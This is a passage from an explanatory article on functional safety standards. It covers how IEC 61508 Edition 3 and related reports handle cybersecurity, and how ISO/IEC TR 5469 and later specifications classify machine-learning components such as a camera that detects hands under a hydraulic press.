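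By October 2016 Schoitsch and Schmittner were unhappy with the working group's progress. They wrote in their slides that it was "unfortunately" discussing the scope again. The group had not settled whom the document was for, or whether to connect IEC 62443 with IEC 61508 or only with the process industry's IEC 61511. Schoitsch and Schmittner wanted a generic specification that each sector could adapt, as sectors do with IEC 61508. The AIT stayed involved. Schmittner and Schoitsch (2017), in *Safety and Security Co-Engineering*, addressed the working group that February, and Schoitsch and Schober gave their talk on the Austrian industrial viewpoint in December 2018.

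The result appeared in May 2019 as IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation*, known as IEC TR 63069. Schoitsch got his way on the disputed point, since the report covers all parts of IEC 61508. Other sectors may use it if they apply both series. It contains guiding principles, recommended activities for each lifecycle stage, and sections on incident handling and on trade-offs between safety and security. A passage in its introduction about "complex systems of that kind" becoming connected closely matches one that Schoitsch and AIT colleagues had published in 2015. Either AIT supplied the wording or both texts drew on the ad hoc group's papers.

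But the specification had become a technical report, which is only informative. At 30 pages, it is also short for a template meant for whole industries. Ladkin called it "awful" in 2022 and complained that a proposal to turn it into a specification changed little. That plan is still being pursued through DIN's *Framework for safety and security*, a German project begun in April 2025 to produce an IEC/TS 63069 with "requirements and recommendations" on applying both series.

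### The case for keeping security out

Leaving security to other standards has serious arguments in its favor. Security specialists already maintain IEC 62443. IEC 61508 changes very slowly, while attackers find new methods every month, so detailed security rules from 2010 would be a liability today. A SIL also stands for a target probability, and nobody can calculate that probability for an attack.

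The last argument is weaker than it sounds, because the same is true of software faults, which IEC 61508 covers. But a software fault does damage only when its triggering conditions happen to occur, and in a well-tested program that may be rare. An attacker can search for those conditions and produce them at will. Good development methods therefore support a claim of "0.002 per demand" only as long as nobody is trying to defeat the function.

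The maintenance teams disagreed about whether IEC 61508 should require a security analysis, though hardly anyone wanted it to explain how to do one. In *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508*, Ladkin (2019) reported that a task group of about 15 members was considering two incompatible proposals. His own would change the "should" to "shall", so that developers would have to analyse the security risks, write requirements against the vulnerabilities, fulfil them and document it all. The rival proposal would remove every mention of cybersecurity from the standard, including the hazard analysis and the requirements. Its supporters compared security to electrical safety, which has its own standards and which IEC 61508 does not mention explicitly.

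That comparison isn't convincing. An electric shock from the controller's housing injures someone but leaves the safety function working, whereas an attack can act through the safety function itself. Ladkin argued similarly in July 2019 that a program may deserve its rating for use at SIL 3 when assessed but lose it when someone exploits a vulnerability, so developers should have to show that it keeps the rating. He went through all of Part 3 and wrote about 15 pages of changes. One of his first two reviewers thought the text could be shorter, and the other found it pointless.

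Andrew Banks, another member of the mailing list, took a middle position. He thought ISO 26262 was right to require people to consider security and go no deeper. Ladkin (2019), in *IEC 61508 and cybersecurity*, supported this, but wanted the standard to state when to consider security and what documents should result. He reported that colleagues "strenuously disputed" even that. He blamed large companies that keep their safety and security departments apart and want the standards kept apart too. He estimated that taking part in the standards work cost about €23,000 a year, which such companies can easily afford. This is one side's account of a confidential argument. Ladkin does not name Schoitsch or anyone else as a supporter of the rival proposal, and Schoitsch's 2016 slides cannot show where he stood in 2019.

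Simply referring to IEC 62443 has its own limits. A railway specialist whom Ladkin quotes pointed out that his industry can't fence in its equipment the way a factory can. Factories are changing too, and in his 2022 conference talk Schoitsch presented a working group's draft recommendations for extending IEC 62443 to "smart" manufacturing, where machines join and leave a production line as needed. IEC 62443 divides a plant into protected zones, and a device may lose that protection while someone moves it between zones. An attacker could also slip in a harmful configuration, because changes in such a factory are normal "and therefore not always suspicious". The draft recommended that each device have some basic protection of its own and that only authorised sources be able to start a change. Schoitsch was reporting the group's work, but it supports his older point that security depends on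 how a system changes in use.

### What Edition 3 requires

When the committee draft came out in October 2022, Ladkin told his mailing list that it "essentially completely left out" cybersecurity. From December 2019 he had reduced his role in the maintenance teams because of how they handled the subject.

The later drafts include slightly more on security. In the February 2025 draft of Part 1, IEC still requires the hazard and risk analysis to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions. The draft sets no requirements on attacks outside that phase, but it adds that if an assessment finds a reasonably foreseeable security risk, "it is essential that measures be taken" in all relevant phases of the system and software lifecycles. That sentence is the closest any of these texts comes to Schoitsch's idea, although it uses "essential" rather than the mandatory "shall".

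The sentence is missing from the scope that IEC published for the final draft in 2026. The scope still has the exception for the hazard and risk analysis in clause 7.4.2.3, and notes that refer readers to IEC 62443, the ISO/IEC 27000 family and IEC TR 63069. IEC's summary shows that the scope of Part 2 has the same limit, so Schoitsch's wish for changes there led to a disclaimer.

Only the title of his proposal for Part 3 is public, but the AIT's five points for ISO 26262 give a fair idea of what he wanted. Edition 3 fully meets only one of them, treating security as a risk factor in the hazard analysis, and Edition 2 already did that. Edition 3 covers security measures by referring to other documents. It has no requirement to resolve conflicts between safety and security, to consider security in validation, or to keep considering it throughout the lifecycle. IEC TR 63069 offers advice on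 conflicts and the lifecycle, but IEC 61508 mentions it only in a note, and under IEC's drafting rules a note cannot contain a requirement. Even if the report becomes a specification, developers who follow IEC 61508 will be free to ignore it unless a customer, regulator or sector standard requires it.

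## Can a component that learns be part of a safety function?

IEC 61508 lets developers claim a SIL for software because people have specified, reviewed and tested it in a prescribed way. A trained neural network undermines most of those steps. If a network has to recognise a hand under the ram of a hydraulic press from camera images, programmers write the code that does the arithmetic, but nobody writes a rule for what a hand looks like. Training adjusts the network's parameters, often millions of them, until the network gives the right answers for a collection of labelled pictures. According to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), the techniques in IEC 61508 are not enough on their own, because the design of such a model determines how it learns but not what it learns.

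The pictures a component learns from take the place of a specification. With ordinary software, an assessor can pick one requirement, find the code that fulfils it and look up the test. A collection of pictures has no separate requirements to trace. ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards published in an identical national edition as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), discusses this problem at length. A goal such as "detect all pedestrians" doesn't specify whether a person in a wheelchair counts as one. Some sensor standards avoid part of the difficulty by defining detection as a certain number of pixels or measurements within a tolerance, whatever technology produces them.

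Inspecting the code doesn't help much either. A single picture passes through nearly all the code of a typical network, so one test can give almost full code coverage while revealing very little about how well the network recognises hands. Corrections are also harder to check. In ordinary software, engineers usually design the measures against different hazards so that each can be verified separately. But adding pictures of gloved hands to a network's training data may make it worse at recognising bare ones. Ladkin (2022), in *ISO/IEC DTR 5469 out for review*, points to a result from Ross Anderson's group at Cambridge, which changed the order of the same training data and got networks that behaved differently. So even a complete archive of the training pictures does not determine how the network will behave.

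Some systems called AI don't have these problems. Engineers can follow the usual lifecycle if they set the parameters of a simple model by hand, or if they can analyse and verify what a learning algorithm has produced.

### The entry in Edition 2

The 2010 edition's tables of software techniques contain one entry on the subject, "artificial intelligence – fault correction". IEC gives it no recommendation at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4, the same ratings as dynamic reconfiguration. The entry covers AI that helps a system predict and correct its own faults, using rules that developers can derive from the specification and check against it. This description fits the expert systems of the 1990s better than a neural network trained on images.

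The main obstacle to using AI in a safety function is the rest of Part 3, because the developer of the press camera can't supply much of the evidence it requires. The entry doesn't ban such use, since "not recommended" isn't a prohibition and the entry isn't about a network that performs the safety function itself.

### Schoitsch's view in 2022

Schoitsch described the same obstacle in his AI4CSM report of December 2022. In his view, the functional safety community had no well-accepted method "at the moment" for evaluating AI components, particularly those based on machine learning, and deriving evidence of their safety. He thought engineers needed specific guidance on which type of AI function they could use in critical systems, and under which circumstances, but he did not conclude that they should keep AI out.

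He presented TR 5469, then still a draft, as the attempt to provide this guidance, but he didn't say in his report that he wrote any of it.

The working group behind it deals with "trustworthiness", which Schoitsch explains as covering the interests of all stakeholders, including safety, security, dependability and performance. He lists ethics separately, with documents such as ISO/IEC TR 24368 on ethical and societal concerns. For cars, he thought ethical guidelines mattered where AI makes decisions that affect vulnerable road users, privacy or people's freedom to choose a driving mode. However, TR 24368 is a technical report, so an assessor cannot enforce it.

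### Technology classes and usage levels

The committees classify AI in two ways, by how well existing methods can handle the technology and by what developers use it for. Developers can build and review Class I technology with existing functional safety standards. For Class II, these standards are not fully sufficient, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. For Class III, no such methods are known.

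One component can contain elements of several classes. The software libraries that a neural network runs on can be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III.

The usage levels depend on how close the AI comes to the safety function:

| Usage level | Where developers use AI | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system | It can make decisions automatically |
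| A2 | In the safety-related system | It cannot make decisions automatically, as in some diagnostics |
| B1 | Only during development, for example as an offline tool | The function developed with it can make decisions automatically |
| B2 | Only during development, for example as an offline tool | The function developed with it cannot make decisions automatically |
| C | Outside the safety function | It can affect the function indirectly, for example by changing how often the function has to act |
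| D | Outside the safety function | Segregation and control of its behaviour prevent any effect on the function |

The recommendations follow from the combination:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Existing risk reduction concepts | Existing concepts with additional requirements | No adequate methods known in 2024 |
| D | Existing risk reduction concepts | Existing risk reduction concepts | Existing risk reduction concepts |

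At level D the class makes no difference, because a failure of the AI cannot affect the safety function. The difficult cases are in Class II, for which the 2024 text has no fixed list of requirements. Developers have to compile one for each use from the later chapters, which cover testing, monitoring, system architecture and data management.

Schoitsch's summary of the draft closely matches the published scheme, which has the same three classes and six levels. Most of the changes make the text more cautious. He gave "uncritical diagnostics" as the example for A2, but the published text refers to diagnostics in general, with a warning that the evaluation can change if safety depends on them. A new note limits level C to AI that clearly adds risk reduction and whose failure is not critical. He called the contents of the table "recommendations", whereas the committees now call the whole scheme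 an example. The final table also has footnotes on learning that are not in his summary.

### Three stages from data to output

For technology that existing standards can't fully handle, the committees divide the work into three stages: acquiring data, deriving knowledge from the data and human experts, and processing new inputs to produce outputs. Training belongs to the second stage. Developers define desirable properties for each stage, choose methods for achieving them, and derive acceptance criteria from the methods.

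For the press camera, a property of the first stage might be that the pictures cover every kind of glove used in the factory. The method could be a survey of the workplace, and the criterion a minimum number of correctly labelled pictures for each kind. In the second stage, the developers might require that repeated training runs give similar results, and in the third, that the network still recognises a hand in poor light.

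Even when all the criteria are met, an overall argument has to connect them to a principle for accepting risk, such as reducing it as far as is reasonably practicable. The committees mention an assurance case, similar to the safety case Schoitsch proposed for Part 3 in 2015, as one way to present this argument. Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), in *AI and Functional safety*, also recommend a safety case for AI, calling IEC 61508 "somewhat outdated" and noting that TR 5469 is only informative.

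In principle, developers can get the evidence in two ways. They can analyse the finished network until people understand its behaviour, which would move it into Class I if they succeeded completely, or they can judge it indirectly by how carefully they built it. IEC 61508 already relies on the second approach for ordinary software. But decades of experience support established programming methods, and there is much less evidence of how far good data management lowers the rate of dangerous errors.

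### One classifier in three positions

The following illustration is not from TR 5469. The camera above the press uses the same network in all three cases, and the developers have stopped training it.

The classifier alone stops the press when it detects a hand under the ram. This is level A1, and the classifier is in Class II at best. Suppose the function needs SIL 2, which allows fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, and the operator reaches into the press ten times an hour. If every missed hand counts as a dangerous failure, the classifier must miss fewer than one hand in 10 million.

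Tests alone can hardly show that. If the network misses a hand with probability *p*, it passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have 95% confidence that *p* is below the limit of 10⁻⁷, the developers need (1 − 10⁻⁷)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which takes about 30 million tests without a single miss. The pictures must also represent real conditions, and successive frames of one video do not count as independent. The developers would therefore need strong evidence from other sources, or a different design.

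**The classifier supports diagnostics.** A conventional light curtain now stops the press when a hand breaks one of its beams. If the classifier detects a hand and the curtain hasn't reacted, it reports a possible fault to the maintenance crew. This is level A2. If the engineers assume in their SIL calculation that the classifier finds 90% of the curtain's faults, the safety function depends on the classifier and they need evidence for that figure. If they assume nothing, the classifier is only an additional check.

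**A conventional system backs up the classifier.** The light curtain still stops the press, and the classifier works in the ordinary controls, slowing the ram when a hand comes near. This is level C, because the curtain has to act more often when the classifier fails. The engineers should design the curtain as if the classifier were absent. If they choose a lower SIL for the curtain because they expect fewer demands, the classifier's failure becomes critical and the case no longer fits level C. They could reach level D by using the classifier only to count how often people reach in, on a computer that cannot affect the curtain or the press.

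The border between C and D is easy to misjudge. In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), AI shows operators how leaking hydrogen is likely to spread, while an independent emergency shutdown uses conventional safety logic. The developers chose level D. The shutdown would work without the AI, but an operator who trusts a wrong prediction might react too late and increase the demand on the shutdown. That looks more like level C, for which a Class II model needs additional evidence.

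A press is also an easy case because stopping it is safe. In an architecture that Myklebust and colleagues adapted from TR 5469, a supervisor compares the AI's outputs with a safe range, restricts them, and switches to a simple backup when necessary. For the press, the backup only needs to stop the ram. A car in the fast lane of a motorway has no such simple safe state, so its backup must do much more.

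### Fixed networks and networks that go on learning

All three cases assume that the network doesn't change after the developers test it. In the published table, AI at levels A1 to C may learn only during development, and only AI at level D can learn in use. The committees limit learning in use because a function that keeps changing moves away from its tested behaviour. Even a change that improves the function on average could make it worse at handling rare, dangerous situations.

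Under this rule, developers can still collect new pictures, retrain the network in the laboratory, test it again and install it under IEC 61508's procedure for modifications. The committees suggest planning such changes in advance, with a protocol for what may trigger a change and what has to follow it. They relate learning by an individual robot to dynamic reconfiguration, because such learning changes the network's parameters during operation. Schoitsch's run-time certification would not solve the problem of learning during operation, because it checks conditions that people approved beforehand.

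A fixed network can also become unsafe, because the world around it changes. A new camera may give slightly different colours, or autumn light may differ from the light in the training pictures. The committees call this data drift. In concept drift, the right answer changes. If the factory speeds up its machines, a distance that used to be safe may become too short, even though the pictures look the same.

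Myklebust and colleagues therefore propose separate components for monitoring and updating the AI, with a person in charge of both. The person decides when to retrain the network, and a retested version replaces the old one. This is sensible for slow changes such as drift, but it offers less protection in an emergency, where human supervision can even add risk. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who hasn't noticed black ice and takes over from an automated car because he doesn't understand why it is going so slowly.

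### Criticism of the scheme

André Steimers and Thomas Bömer of IFA, the German institute for occupational safety, criticised the draft in *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, published by KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation. They welcomed the draft's material on the risks of AI and how to reduce them, but had two objections to the classification.

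The usage levels do not reflect how dangerous the whole system is. A classifier that stops a toy train and one that stops a press would both be at A1. The published text partly resolves this, because the usual hazard analysis still determines the SIL, whether or not the system contains AI. But the table does not connect SILs with classes, so an assessor cannot tell from it whether a Class II network is acceptable at SIL 3.

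Second, the report defines its technology classes by whether functional safety standards can handle the technology, not by the technology's own features, yet the committees wrote the report because those standards did not address AI. This objection is largely right. An engineer who reads "Class II" learns that suitable methods exist but still has to find them, which is most of the work. Two assessors who disagree about which methods are adequate could place the same network in different classes. Steimers and Bömer thought the report's chapter on the properties of AI, such as complexity and transparency, would be a better basis for the classes, but the final version kept the old definition.

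Ladkin went further. In June 2022 he recalled arguing the previous year that the report's writers "had got the wrong end of the stick". *No safe AI standardization in sight at present* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2025), a conference paper from Turin, investigated TR 5469 more than a year after it appeared, and its title shows that dissatisfaction continued.

### The specification that follows

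ISO/IEC TS 22440, the work of a joint group from the committees on AI and functional safety, addresses this question. It is a technical specification, so it can contain requirements. BSI, the British standards body, says it is needed because existing general standards do not comprehensively address AI in safety-critical systems, which makes it difficult for industries to adopt AI in those systems.

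It began as a single document. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* shows that this project ended on 6 May 2024 with the stage code 20.98, which Schoitsch explains as "deletion". The code is misleading here because ISO/IEC registered Part 1 of a new series on the same day. Part 1 contains requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* explains that developers are meant to use the requirements together with the functional safety standards that apply to their product. The series therefore does not replace IEC 61508.

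Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs, described the direction of the work in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, just before a meeting in Sydney that October. Some people would prefer light rules for risk reduction below SIL 1, but he was wary of developers who feed data into a system and are pleased when it behaves well. He wanted the AI community to learn to manage requirements and configurations and to prove that a concept is valid. He also thought that a manufacturer might one day have to defend not using AI that could have prevented an accident.

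Part 3 of the series is a committee draft, still well short of publication, and its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. Myklebust and colleagues expect a European standard to follow, which manufacturers could use to show that they comply with EU law. They also expect certification bodies to ask for the reports and specifications, so TS 22440 may affect products before any law refers to it.

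### The automotive counterpart

The car industry already has a separate document, ISO/PAS 8800, which went to publication in October 2024. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is faster to publish than a full standard. Schoitsch reported in 2022 that AI4CSM partners were contributing to seven of the nine teams drafting it.

Developers use it with ISO 26262, which covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a camera is dazzled. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study on estimating a battery's charge, describes how to use the three together. Engineers derive safety requirements for the vehicle, assign some of them to the AI system, and revise the vehicle's safety concept if the AI can't meet them.

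This process works best when someone can turn an acceptable risk for the whole car into an error rate for the AI. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that this has already been done, which is not the case for cars that drive themselves until they ask the driver to take over. Work began in June 2026 on a technical report listed as DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*.

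### What Edition 3 does about AI

TR 5469 gave readers some reason to expect changes to IEC 61508. In an annex covering each technique in Part 3, the committees note that the entries for AI fault correction and dynamic reconfiguration are under review for future editions, in line with the AI committee's work. But Steimers and Bömer had written in their article on the draft that the revision made no provision for AI.

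They were nearly right. IEC's summary of the final draft of Part 1 lists a clarification of the scope that describes artificial intelligence as a "software technology class". The summary names a clause with requirements for human factors and another for security, but none for AI, and otherwise refers to outside guidance. So the classes and usage levels of TR 5469 have not become requirements in Part 1. The two entries under review are in the tables of Part 3, whose final text is still unpublished. In any case, a new rating for AI fault correction would have little relevance to the press camera, because its network has to detect a hand, not correct a fault.

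Calling AI a class of software makes it hard for a manufacturer to argue that a neural network is new and therefore outside the scope of IEC 61508. The developers of the press camera still have to show that their software is fit for its SIL, and to look outside the standard for methods suited to a trained network.
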